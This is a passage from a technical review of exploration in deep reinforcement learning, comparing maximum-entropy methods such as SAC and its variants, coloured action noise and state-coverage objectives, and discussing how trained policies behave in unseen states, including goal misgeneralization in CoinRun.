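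The Gaussian also made the good state look worse. SAC learned a standard deviation of only 0.027 there to keep the Gaussian's tails away from the −20 penalty. This gives an entropy of about −2.2 nats, compared with −1.6 for a uniform distribution over the safe interval.

Lowering α fixes this case, but Zhang and colleagues show that for any α above 0, some reward in the bad state would still mislead the agent. With α = 0.2, that reward would have to exceed about 0.54, so the agent could lose at most about 0.46 by going there. Losses can grow in longer tasks because the agent receives an entropy bonus at every step. At γ = 0.99, a permanent difference in entropy counts about 100 times as much as the same difference in a single step.

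They also prove that, for any decision in an environment with continuous actions, inserting extra states after it can make the maximum-entropy policy arbitrarily bad at that decision without changing the best ordinary policy. More exploration would not help, because the bad policy is optimal under the maximum-entropy objective. The proof relies on states designed to cause the problem, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

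### Vehicles, quadrotors and quadrupeds

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in simulated control tasks, using SAC with α = 0.2 and PPO without an entropy bonus. PPO did better on three of the six tasks: steering a fast vehicle along a curved path, flying a quadrotor along a straight path, and making a four-legged robot walk. All three require precise actions at moments when a mistake is hard to undo.

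SAC quickly learned to fly the quadrotor when it controlled only overall thrust and pitch. When it had the harder task of setting the speeds of all four rotors, it failed every time, while PPO could still learn.

The researchers helped explain the failures by training a second set of critics on the same data as SAC's usual critics, but without entropy in the targets. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the usual critics gave their highest value to an action that took it further off. The reward-only critics gave their highest values to a small set of actions that steered back and braked, as PPO had learned to do. The replay buffer therefore contained enough information to find a good action, so poor exploration probably did not cause that mistake.

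SAC did better on the other three tasks: Hopper, the one-legged robot; Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upright and balance; and Obstacle2D, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach its goal. In Obstacle2D, PPO moved straight towards the goal because this earned immediate reward, and got stuck in front of the wall as its policy became less random. SAC's entropy reward gave it the same preference for states with more freedom of action that had harmed the vehicle, but here that preference led it towards the ends of the wall and from there to the goal.

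SAC and PPO differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of entropy. A better test is the researchers' adaptive variant, SAC-AdaEnt, which keeps most of SAC unchanged. For each state in a batch, it samples several actions and compares how the two sets of critics rate them. The actor uses the usual critics if the ratings are similar and the reward-only critics if they differ too much. The table gives average returns, plus or minus one standard deviation (higher is better).

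| Task | SAC, α = 0.2 | SAC, tuned α | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2004 ± 868 | −1552 ± 637 | −1250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3484 ± 324 | 2572 ± 901 | 3285 ± 958 |

With SAC-AdaEnt, the vehicle braked and returned to its path, and the quadrotor produced enough lift to follow its route. The evidence is clearer for the quadrotor because the vehicle's results vary widely between runs. On Acrobot and Obstacle2D, SAC-AdaEnt did about as well as SAC. Tuning α automatically was less reliable: it helped the vehicle but made the quadrotor worse, and it never beat PPO on the tasks where SAC had struggled. Because α is a single coefficient, tuning it can't remove the entropy reward only in the few states where it does harm.

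SAC-AdaEnt keeps the actor's entropy term in every state but removes the credit for later entropy in the states it flags. In those states, it works more like the entropy bonus in A2C. The researchers used it to test their explanation and don't recommend it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of critics across all possible actions becomes unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

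### Does the critic need entropy at all?

Yu and colleagues had already tested a simpler change in 2022. SAC uses entropy in the actor's update, where it keeps the current choice random, and in the critics' targets, where it rewards the agent for reaching certain states. Their variant SACLite removes entropy from the targets but keeps it in the actor's update. Another variant, SACZero, keeps entropy in the targets but subtracts its running average.

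In the example with the good and bad states, if α = 1, SACLite's change would give the states values of almost exactly 1 and −1, so the exact policy would choose the good state about 88% of the time.

Yu and colleagues were particularly concerned about tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails, because the entropy reward stops then too. Their simplest example is a chain of five cells in which each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the last cell. With α = 0.2, a fully random policy also receives an entropy reward of about 0.14 per step, for a net gain of 0.09, so the agent does better by never finishing. SAC made almost no progress with this fixed α, while both variants learned the task. When α could change, SAC also learned the task, but took longer.

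A simulated two-legged walker trained with SAC did something similar. Partway through training, it did the splits and stayed on the ground without moving forward, which avoided the penalty for falling and collected entropy reward until the time limit. This behaviour persisted for a while even after α had become very small. If entropy is negative, the agent instead has an incentive to end the episode early.

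The main experiments covered 26 tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, driving and navigation with safety constraints. SACLite usually matched SAC and sometimes did much better:

- On two of four manipulation tasks, pushing a box and picking one up, SAC did much worse than SACLite.
- On four standard walking and running tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, the two were very close.
- On eight tasks from another benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, SACLite was much better on three and almost the same on the rest.

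The manipulation tasks never end early, so the incentive to prolong an episode can't explain those results. One possible reason is that changes in α keep shifting the critics' targets. SACZero removes much of this shift, and on the pushing task it did about as well as SACLite. On the picking task it still did worse, which suggests that the agent also gave up some reward to gain entropy.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small test with a new obstacle, modelled on an experiment by Eysenbach and Levine, who prove that maximum-entropy training gives some protection against disturbances. SAC averaged a return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68, so the entropy reward in the critic made no visible difference in this task. Because both agents were still sampling their actions, the test gives little evidence about how their mean actions would have performed.

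More recent experiments support the finding for tasks with a finite set of actions. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) removed entropy from the critic in a version of SAC for such tasks and found large improvements across 20 Atari games. But with a fixed entropy coefficient tuned for each game, the algorithm did well with or without entropy in the critic. The main problem in these games therefore seems to be combining critic entropy with automatic tuning of the coefficient. When they removed entropy from the actor as well, the policy quickly lost its randomness and performed badly.

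### Entropy over a whole trajectory

Another approach keeps later entropy in the objective but estimates it separately. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, train one critic, Q_r, to predict future reward and another, Q_e, to predict future entropy. Neither critic's target contains α. The actor then maximises

Q_r(s, a) + α [−log π(a|s) + Q_e(s, a)].

In ordinary SAC, every change in α makes the critics' estimates slightly out of date, because the values they predict depend on α. With separate critics for reward and entropy, a new α takes effect immediately in the actor's update, and the critics' predictions remain valid for the current policy.

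The second change is to the entropy target. Zhan and colleagues tune α so that the discounted entropy over the whole trajectory matches a budget, which the agent can distribute unevenly across states. SAC's target already applies only to an average, so their criticism that SAC imposes the same entropy on every state overstates the difference. The new method adds an estimate of the entropy still to come from each state, whereas SAC's tuning uses only the entropy of the current step.

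DSAC-E adds both changes to DSAC-T, an improved version of SAC that predicts the distribution of returns as well as their average. DSAC-E scored 12,542 on Humanoid, a simulated human figure that learns to run, compared with 10,829 for DSAC-T. It also improved on DSAC-T by about 21–22% on Ant and Walker2d. The gain on Hopper was 6.6%, smaller than the variation between runs.

Not all of the gain on Humanoid came from the trajectory budget. DSAC-E used a much lower entropy target there, 20 times the usual negative value, because random actions easily make the robot fall. The researchers added the changes one at a time:

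| Version | Average return on Humanoid |
|---|---|
| DSAC-T with its usual target | 10,829 ± 243 |
| With the lower target | 11,455 ± 404 |
| With separate critics as well | 11,786 ± 374 |
| With the trajectory budget as well (DSAC-E) | 12,542 ± 280 |

More than a third of the total improvement came from lowering the entropy target. If the usual target is −1 nat per action dimension, the lower one is −20, which leaves the policy with almost no randomness. Lowering the target even further reduced DSAC-E's score to 11,747.

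Separate critics don't by themselves remove the problem that Zhang, Chang and Gao identified. In their example, the reward critic would give the good and bad states values of 1 and −1, and the entropy critic would give them about −1.61 and 0.69. The actor adds the entropy values, weighted by α, to the reward values, so the bad state still has the higher total once α exceeds 0.87. A lower budget can keep α below that point. SACLite's critic leaves out later entropy, so its exact policy would favour the good state until α reached about 4.7. Above that, the actor's randomness in the good state would incur the −20 penalty too often.

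## How much of the state space each method visits

Random actions broaden the training data only if they take the agent to new states. Researchers comparing exploration methods therefore have to measure which states the agent reaches as well as how random its actions are.

### State coverage and state entropy

State coverage is the share of the state space that the training data contain. If a researcher divides the table into 100 squares and the puck enters 40 of them, the data cover 40% of the puck's possible positions. State entropy uses the same formula as policy entropy, but applies it to states:

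H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

Here d(s) is the share of time steps that the agent spends in state s. State entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state.

Coverage and state entropy can rank agents differently. In a ten-cell maze, an agent that divides its time equally between five cells has a coverage of 50% and a state entropy of 2.32 bits. An agent that enters all ten cells but spends 91% of its time in one and 1% in each of the others has a coverage of 100% but a state entropy of only 0.72 bits. *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (Jain, Lehnert and colleagues, 2023) reports both measures, along with the number of steps an agent takes to visit every state.

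Counting visited cells works in a maze, but a robot's state space has too many cells. Splitting the range of each of the pushing arm's 23 inputs in half gives about 8.4 million, several times the number of steps in many training runs. Hollenstein and colleagues compared alternatives in their 2022 study of action noise. One is the average side length of the smallest box that contains all the data, but an agent that gets stuck at two opposite ends of the space scores highly on this measure even if it has visited almost nothing in between. They instead use the KL divergence, in both directions, between the data and a uniform distribution over the whole space.

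### Long chains and short time steps

Suppose an agent moves along a chain whose goal is 20 steps from the start. In every state, one of two actions moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that picks uniformly at random has to choose correctly 20 times in a row, which has a probability of (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, on each attempt. Most attempts end quickly, so the agent needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the goal for the first time.

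This agent has a policy entropy of 1 bit in every state, the highest possible with two actions. But it spends about half its time at the start, a quarter in the next state and an eighth in the one after, so its state entropy is only about 2 bits. An agent that always moves forward, and restarts after reaching the goal, has a policy entropy of 0 but visits all 21 states equally often, so its state entropy is 4.4 bits.

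Epsilon-greedy noise can do much better or much worse than uniform random actions here, depending on which action the agent prefers. With ε = 0.2, an agent that prefers to move forward does so 90% of the time and reaches the goal in about 12% of attempts. If it prefers the other action, its chance of reaching the goal is one in 10^20. Policy entropy is 0.469 bits in both cases. Until the agent has found a reward, it has no basis for preferring one action over the other.

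In continuous control, independent noise samples also tend to cancel out. If a point's velocity is white noise with standard deviation σ, redrawn every dt seconds, each draw moves the point by σ dt times a standard normal number. There are 1/dt draws in a second, so the variances add up to (1/dt) × σ² dt² = σ² dt, and the point's position after one second has standard deviation σ√dt. This is 0.1σ at 100 steps per second and about 0.03σ at 1,000. If the point instead keeps one random velocity for the whole second, the standard deviation is σ. A faster control loop therefore reduces how far white noise moves the agent, even though σ stays the same.

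Larger noise can compensate for shorter time steps. Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris (2026), in *From Ticks to Flows*, analyse learning in continuous time and give the action noise a variance of 1/dt, so that it still affects the state as the steps shrink. For the point, this would mean multiplying the noise's standard deviation by 10 at 100 steps per second and by about 32 at 1,000. A real motor has a maximum torque and could not follow most of those commands.

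The alternative is to make successive noise draws similar. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, drove a simulated Fetch robot arm with noise alone for 100 episodes of 50 steps. The table gives the farthest distance the gripper moved from its starting point in each episode, averaged over all episodes.

| Noise | Farthest distance |
|---|---|
| White (β = 0) | 24.5 cm |
| Pink (β = 1) | 47.0 cm |
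| Red (β = 2) | 61.4 cm |

All three noises have the same distribution at any single step. Policy entropy is calculated one step at a time, so it is the same for all three, even though red noise took the gripper two and a half times as far as white noise.

### What SAC does before it finds a reward

SAC's objective counts entropy in future states, so one might expect it to lead the agent to new places. Before the agent has found any reward, it usually gives no such guidance. Every r_t is then 0, and only the entropy terms remain:

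J(π) = α E[ Σ γ^t H(π(·|s_t)) ]

Suppose that the same n actions are available in every state and that every episode lasts the same number of steps. Policy entropy in any state is at most log n. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random reaches this maximum at every step, so it is optimal for any α above 0. The agent gains nothing by going to one state rather than another, because it can get the same entropy in all of them. In the 20-step chain, the ideal maximum-entropy agent would therefore also reach the goal about once in a million attempts.

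Both conditions matter. The maximum-entropy agent in the earlier example preferred a state with two actions to a state with only one. When episodes ended at a goal, the entropy reward could make the agent delay reaching it. Neither preference depends on whether a state is new.

With continuous actions, entropy is highest when the policy spreads evenly over the allowed range, which SAC's squashed Gaussian can only approximate. SAC also samples fresh noise at each step, so López and Cruz describe its exploration as white noise whose size depends on the state.

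In practice, a SAC agent deviates somewhat from this optimum because its critics start with random errors. If policy entropy is above the target, automatic tuning lowers α, which gives those errors more influence over the actions. The errors may move the agent in a consistent direction for a while, but the objective does not direct it towards states it hasn't visited. Once the agent finds a reward, its Q-values differ between actions and its exploration is no longer uniform.

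### Wider coverage, often worse policies

Hollenstein and colleagues tested how noise affects coverage and learning in 14,400 training runs. They combined six tasks, four algorithms, two types of noise, five noise scales and three schedules, and repeated each combination with 20 random seeds. At 100 points in each run, they measured how widely the noisy policy explored the state space and how much reward the policy earned without noise. They averaged each measure over the run.

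The table gives rank correlations for runs with constant noise. A value of 1 means two quantities always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises. "Performance" is the average return without noise.

| Task | Noise scale and coverage | Noise scale and performance | Coverage and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
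| HalfCheetah | 0.75 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Walker2D | 0.63 | −0.81 | −0.44 |
| Reacher (moving a fingertip to a target) | 0.69 | −0.56 | −0.88 |
| Hopper | −0.17 | −0.87 | 0.15 |
| All six | 0.56 | −0.31 | −0.03 |

Larger noise widened coverage in every task except Hopper, where it was more likely to knock the robot over and end the episode early. But performance improved with larger noise only in Mountain Car and the pendulum task, where the agent has to swing back and forth, moving away from the goal before it can reach it. The other four tasks reward progress as the agent makes it. Hollenstein and colleagues suggest that exploring close to a good trajectory is more useful in those tasks than wide coverage.

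Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise covered more of the state space than white noise in five of the six tasks, but neither type led to better policies overall. White noise collected more reward during exploration in every task except Mountain Car, because Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise is correlated over time and so is also more likely to carry the agent away from a good trajectory.

Reducing the noise to zero over the course of training improved average performance in four of the six tasks. It also weakened the correlation between noise scale and performance from −0.31 to −0.12, so a poor choice of scale did less harm. With this schedule, an agent can explore widely while it is still looking for a reward and then collect more data near the policy it has found.

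The coverage figures describe how widely the agent explored at a typical point in training, not the full range of states in the replay buffer. An agent that explores narrowly at each point could therefore have low coverage figures even if its policy changes enough over training to build up broad data.

### Pink noise and schedules of noise colour

Too much correlation can also limit coverage. López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, simulated points moving randomly in a square 2,000 units wide. After 10,000 steps, points driven by white noise had stayed near the centre, while those driven by red noise tended to get stuck at the edges. Values of β between 0.5 and 1 gave the best balance. White noise would have been enough in a smaller square, and red noise would have done better in a larger one.

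This helps explain why pink noise has become a common recommendation. According to López and Cruz, Eberhard and colleagues found in 2023 that pink noise did about as well on standard benchmarks as the best constant noise colour for each task.

López and colleagues then asked whether the noise colour should change during training. They analysed videos of four infants between 8 and 30 weeks old, recorded over 19 sessions, and found that their wrist and ankle movements resembled coloured noise. The fitted value of β rose from about 0.69 to 0.88 over this period. Based on this, they tested a schedule that raises β from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, using SAC and TD3 on 12 tasks.

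The schedule had the highest average score, but by a small margin. With TD3 it scored 0.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.23 for white noise. The difference was larger with SAC, at 0.21 against −0.10, but a constant β of 0.75 reached 0.19. The schedule beat white noise in 56% of paired runs, which was barely statistically significant. The scores also come from training episodes, which include the exploration noise, so they don't directly measure how well the policies perform without it.

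Individual tasks differed far more than the averages suggest. On Mountain Car with SAC, red noise scored about 2.5 standard deviations above white noise. In two of the four point-maze tasks, red noise was the worst choice for SAC by more than a standard deviation.

López and Cruz separated the effect of noise colour early in training from its effect later. They trained SAC on four manipulation tasks with all 49 combinations of seven starting and seven final colours, as well as with gSDE, using 30 seeds for each. The agent received no useful reward until it succeeded, but hindsight experience replay let it learn from failures by treating a position it had reached as the goal.

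The starting colour had a clear effect on only one task, moving the gripper to a target, where constant pink noise raised the average success rate over training from 0.55 to 0.67 and red noise raised it to 0.66. On a task that required picking up a block, 15 of the 48 coloured strategies led to significantly slower learning than white noise, possibly because correlated noise also acts on the gripper's fingers and can hold them open or closed for too long to grasp anything. No strategy significantly improved the final success rate across the four tasks.

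The final colour made no measurable difference to learning. López and Cruz suggest this is because SAC reduces its own randomness as training proceeds, so there is less noise left for the colour to affect. But finishing with red noise instead of white reduced the jerkiness of the arm's commands by 40–50%. They recommend red noise for this kind of robot learning mainly because it is smoother, which should reduce vibration and wear on a physical robot, though they have not yet tested this on one.

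In these results, how far the noise reached was only loosely connected to how well the agent learned. Red noise alone moved the gripper much farther than white noise, but it helped noticeably on only one of the four tasks. Hindsight replay may be part of the reason, since it lets the agent learn something even from episodes that stay close to the start.

### Rewarding the agent for coverage

Noise gives the agent no information about where it has already been. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) note in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* that noise generally works well when rewards guide the agent at every step. When rewards are rare, researchers more often add a bonus for novelty, but the bonus can draw the agent into parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

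Their own method uses one policy to pursue the ordinary reward and another to seek out transitions where the critic's prediction is most wrong. During data collection, the agent chooses between the two policies' proposed actions. Combined with SAC, this worked across tasks with frequent rewards, rare rewards and penalties for acting, without retuning for each.

A more direct approach is to maximise the entropy of the distribution of states the agent visits. Hazan and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2019, often called MaxEnt, which is different from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning despite the similar name. The method builds up a collection of policies, training each new one with a reward close to −log d(s), where d(s) is how often the existing collection visits state s. The reward is therefore higher in rarely visited states.

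In the 20-step chain, this reward would solve the problem that random actions leave unsolved. A uniform random agent spends half its time at the start, so the reward there is 1 bit. It rises to 2 bits in the next state, 3 in the one after that, and so on. This increase encourages the agent to keep advancing long before it reaches the goal. In a large environment, the method has to estimate d(s), which is much harder than counting visits to 21 states.

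An agent can also visit more of the state space if it remembers where it has been. To visit every cell of a corridor, an agent that starts in the middle has to go to one end and then turn back. It may need to move left in a cell the first time and right the second time, which it can't do reliably if its policy depends only on its current position. Jain and colleagues therefore give their agent a record of the states it has visited in the current episode. For each possible action, the agent adds this record to a prediction of the states it will visit next. It then takes the action with the highest predicted state entropy for the whole episode.

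On grids with two or four rooms, Hazan and colleagues' method visited about 50–60% of the cells in one episode, while Jain and colleagues' agent visited them all. In a version of the pushing-arm task that counted only the fingertip's position, Hazan and colleagues' method covered about 40% and Jain and colleagues' about 90%. Jain and colleagues' policy was deterministic, so it achieved wider coverage without random actions. However, measuring a single episode favours Jain and colleagues' method, because Hazan and colleagues' method relies on many episodes to even out its visits.

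### When higher state entropy means fewer states

State entropy has its own weakness as a goal, because an agent can raise it by dividing its time more evenly between states it already visits. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose an objective called L1-coverage, which compares a collection of policies p with every other policy π that the agent could follow:

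Ψ(p) = max over π of E_π[ d^π(s, a) / (d^p(s, a) + ε d^π(s, a)) ]

Here d^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at a given step, and d^p(s, a) is the same probability for the collection. The ratio is large for states and actions that π encounters often but the collection rarely does. The average is over the states and actions that π encounters, and the maximum selects the policy that the collection covers worst, so a good collection has a low Ψ.

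The small number ε limits the ratio to 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, a policy that visits the same states as the collection, equally often, contributes about 1. If another policy spends a tenth of its time in states the collection never visits and otherwise matches the collection, those unvisited states contribute 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the total is about 10.9. States that no policy can reach contribute nothing, so the objective doesn't penalise the collection for missing them.

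Amortila and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions about the networks, data collected with a low Ψ let standard algorithms learn a good policy for any reward chosen later. Such data must cover the states that matter for many possible tasks, whereas noise around one policy only has to cover the states that help with the current task.

An experiment on Mountain Car compared L1-coverage with Hazan and colleagues' method and with uniform random exploration. It divided the car's positions and velocities into cells and counted how many each method visited over 10 runs. L1-coverage visited about twice as many cells as either alternative and was the only method to explore both hills. Yet the policies from Hazan and colleagues' method had higher state entropy, because they spread their time more evenly over fewer states.

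The experiment was small, with a two-dimensional state. L1-coverage requires estimates of how often policies visit each state and action, which Amortila and colleagues obtained here by counting. Their theory includes versions for larger state spaces, but the experiment doesn't test whether the advantage holds for a robot with dozens of joints.

### Humanoid robots and parallel simulation

FastTD3, the version of TD3 described earlier, gets varied data for training humanoid robots by running between 128 and 4,096 simulations at once, which may make up for its weak exploration. Seo and colleagues also tried giving each simulation its own noise scale, but found no significant benefit.

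"FastTD3" also applies its approach to SAC and calls the result FastSAC. FastSAC trained much faster than ordinary SAC but was often unstable. The paper suggests this may be because maximising policy entropy is difficult when a robot has many joints to control.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, made FastSAC work partly by limiting its randomness. A widely used version of SAC lets the standard deviation σ(s), before the tanh function, rise as high as e², or about 7.4. With a mean of 0, about 84% of actions would then be above 0.9 or below −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the robot would lurch between extremes. Seo and colleagues capped σ(s) at 1, which reduces this share to about 14%. They also started α at only 0.001 and let automatic tuning adjust it.

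But the limits did not make the policy less random on average than is usual for SAC. The entropy target was 0 for walking and minus half the number of action dimensions for copying human movements, both higher than the common target of minus the number of dimensions. If each action runs from −1 to 1, a target of 0 is equivalent to spreading actions evenly over half the range, compared with about 18% for the common target. The limits therefore mainly prevent extreme randomness, especially early in training.

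For FastTD3, the best noise scales in this setup were between 0.01 and 0.05, far below the maximum of 0.4 in the earlier work. This may be because the simulations already added a lot of variety by changing the robot's mass, the friction and the terrain, and by pushing the robot every few seconds. A push can make a robot stumble in a way that small action noise rarely would.

Both algorithms trained full-body walking policies in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. FastSAC did slightly better in several walking tasks and learned a long dance faster. Seo and colleagues suggest that maximum-entropy training explores more efficiently, but they measured reward in these comparisons, not state coverage. The two algorithms also set their value targets differently, so better exploration remains a hypothesis.

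Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FastDSAC* that SAC struggles with humanoids because it spreads noise too evenly across joints. When more than 20 joints receive independent noise, much of it disturbs joints that need precision, and the robot makes little effective movement. Their method multiplies the standard deviation of each joint's noise by a weight. The weights always average 1, so raising one lowers others. Training determines which joints receive more noise, so a robot could keep its legs steady while it tries different arm movements.

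Uneven weights reduce the entropy of a Gaussian even when their average is fixed, because the entropy depends on the logarithms of the standard deviations. With four joints and weights of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy before the tanh function is about 1.2 nats lower than with equal weights. The network can compensate by increasing the underlying standard deviations, and Xue and colleagues' entropy target of 0 encourages it to do so.

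FastDSAC's final returns were about 1.8 times those of FastTD3 on a difficult basketball task and about 3.5 times on a difficult balance task. FastDSAC also uses a different kind of critic, designed to reduce overestimation, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploration.

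## How a trained network acts in states it never saw

No matter how widely an agent explores, its training data leave out many of the states it could meet later. People often call its behaviour in those states unpredictable, which can mean several things, and an exploration method can affect one of them without affecting the others.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

| Meaning | Pushing arm in an unfamiliar state | How to measure it |
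|---|---|---|
| Random action | The same arm pushes left on one attempt and right on the next | Policy entropy in that state |
| Differences between training runs | One trained arm always pushes left, while another with the same training method always pushes right | Train several agents with different random seeds and compare them in the same states |
| Sensitivity to small changes | The arm pushes left, but would push right if the puck were a millimetre further along | Start twice from almost the same state and track how far the two runs drift apart |
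| Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | The arm skilfully pushes the puck to where the goal used to be | Count how often the agent misses the intended goal but reaches the other one |

A deterministic policy has no randomness in any state, but it can still be unpredictable in the other three ways. The random seed, for instance, sets the network's initial weights and the random draws during training. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) compared six trained agents that controlled the same simulated humanoid. The states they visited hardly overlapped, even between two agents trained with the same algorithm. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a different posture.

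*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measures sensitivity to small changes with the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a tiny difference between two runs grows. After t steps the difference is roughly e^(λt) times its original size, so with λ = 0.1 it grows about 150-fold in 50 steps. If λ is negative, the runs converge. SAC and TD3 both had negative exponents when they moved a point mass or balanced a pole on a cart, and positive ones when they controlled a two-legged walker or a running cheetah. In one test of SAC on the walker task it had trained on, changing the torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different run after about 50 steps. The policy was deterministic, so switching off its randomness had not made the walker's long-term behaviour predictable.

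The usual example of an agent pursuing the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin and counted how often the agent missed it but still reached the end of the level. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies well, so it was not acting randomly.

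Success rates alone can hide this problem, because an agent running to the right may hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with a moved coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Small changes to the training levels can correct the goal an agent learns. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of the level in training, the agent learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

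### What the objectives leave open

Neither action noise nor an entropy reward directly determines what a policy does in an unseen state. The argument has four steps:

1. Training averages over the states in the data. The ordinary objective counts the reward there, and the maximum-entropy objective also counts the policy entropy there.
2. An unseen state contributes nothing to either average. If only the policy's action in that state changed, the training loss would stay the same.
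3. Neither objective therefore directly favours a random, cautious or sensible action in an unseen state.
4. The policy produces an output there anyway. That output depends on the network's initial weights and on how training in other states changed them.

One objection to the first step is that a SAC policy gives every possible action some probability, so its exact objective covers nearly every reachable state. But training uses a finite sample. A random agent in the 20-step chain can reach the goal in principle, but it needs about two million steps, and the goal doesn't affect training until then. Unreachable states have no weight even in the exact objective.

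Training a network in visited states can also produce good behaviour in unvisited ones. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) proves that this may or may not happen in a simple setting, where the policy is a matrix K and the action is K times the state. Suppose every visited state lies along one direction. The part of K that acts on states at right angles to that direction then has no effect on the cost, so gradient descent leaves it at its initial value. But if the system's own motion carries the agent through enough directions, training from a single starting state can extrapolate to others, partially or perfectly depending on the cost. In this proof, the outcome depends on which states the agent visits, regardless of how it reaches them.

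### From a table to a network

When Q-values are stored in a table, an entropy reward appears to make behaviour in unseen states more random. For example, the table might start with small random values, with 0.02 and 0.01 for the two actions in a state the agent never visits. A greedy agent always takes the first action, although the difference is only due to chance. A maximum-entropy agent with α = 0.2 chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so it takes the first with probability 0.512 and the second with probability 0.488.

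Even here the contrast depends on α. At α = 0.002, the same meaningless difference gives probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. The contrast also disappears if the deployed agent takes its most probable action, because it then makes the same arbitrary choice as the greedy agent.

Training also moves a network's outputs for unseen states away from their starting values. Suppose a policy network learns to favour pushing left more as the puck gets further from the centre of the table. At 10 cm, the edge of its training data, it pushes left with a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of 2.2 between its two outputs. If that difference keeps growing in proportion to distance, it reaches 6.6 at 30 cm, and the policy becomes more confident despite having no data there, pushing left with a probability of 0.999.

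*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU classifiers, a common type, normally become highly confident far from their training data. A ReLU network is made up of linear functions, each applying in its own region of the input space. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that moving far enough in one direction leads to a region where a single linear function continues to apply. The gaps between the outputs then generally keep growing, until one class has almost all of the probability.

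The same would happen to a SAC actor built from ReLU units. If the mean of its action distribution before the tanh drifts to 5 while the standard deviation stays at 1, about 99% of its actions exceed 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. The arm would push at almost full torque nearly every time, even though training rewarded randomness.

A network's predictions can instead move towards one constant answer as its inputs become less like the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, reports this tendency in image and text models tested on eight datasets. The constant answer was close to the best one possible without using the input. For a classifier, this means giving each class a probability close to its frequency in the training data, which is usually a high-entropy prediction. The paper traces the effect to the later layers, where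 unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the network's fixed bias terms determined the output.

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues' result applies to inputs that can grow without limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs have fixed bounds, as images do. Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs such as rotated, noisy or redrawn images, and found exceptions to their result, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

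Neither result comes from reinforcement learning. If policies behave like Kang and colleagues' classifiers, then in unseen states they will revert to the best fixed mix of actions for their training states. That mix need not be uniform, and in CoinRun it would probably consist mostly of moving right.

### Policy entropy as a warning signal

If policies were more random in unfamiliar states, their entropy could be used to detect those states. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested this on CoinRun. They reasoned that training makes a policy less random in the states it visits, so high entropy should indicate a state it has not visited.

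They ran PPO 40 times, each time on a different set of four levels, and kept the eight policies that reached the maximum return. They collected states from each policy's four training levels and from new levels, and measured how well entropy separated the two. Their score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), is the chance that a random state from a new level has higher entropy than a random state from a training level. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

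| Detector | Median AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy after one update | 0.74 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Policy entropy after full training | 0.63 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Best of three detectors that ignore the policy | 0.69 | – |

The better detector used a policy that had barely begun to learn. To use it in practice, a researcher would have to save that early network and run it alongside the finished agent. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the image and later concentrates on the features that help it earn reward, which may be less useful for telling levels apart. Their test also counts every state in a new level as unfamiliar. If a policy handles a new level well, its confidence there is justified, but that confidence would still lower the detector's score.

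In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent can use its entropy to tell when it needs help. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun with the coin at the end, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. Whenever the agent's entropy exceeded a threshold, an expert agent chose the action. This worked better than no help, as did using any of four other measures of the policy's uncertainty. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and asking equally often at random moments worked significantly better.

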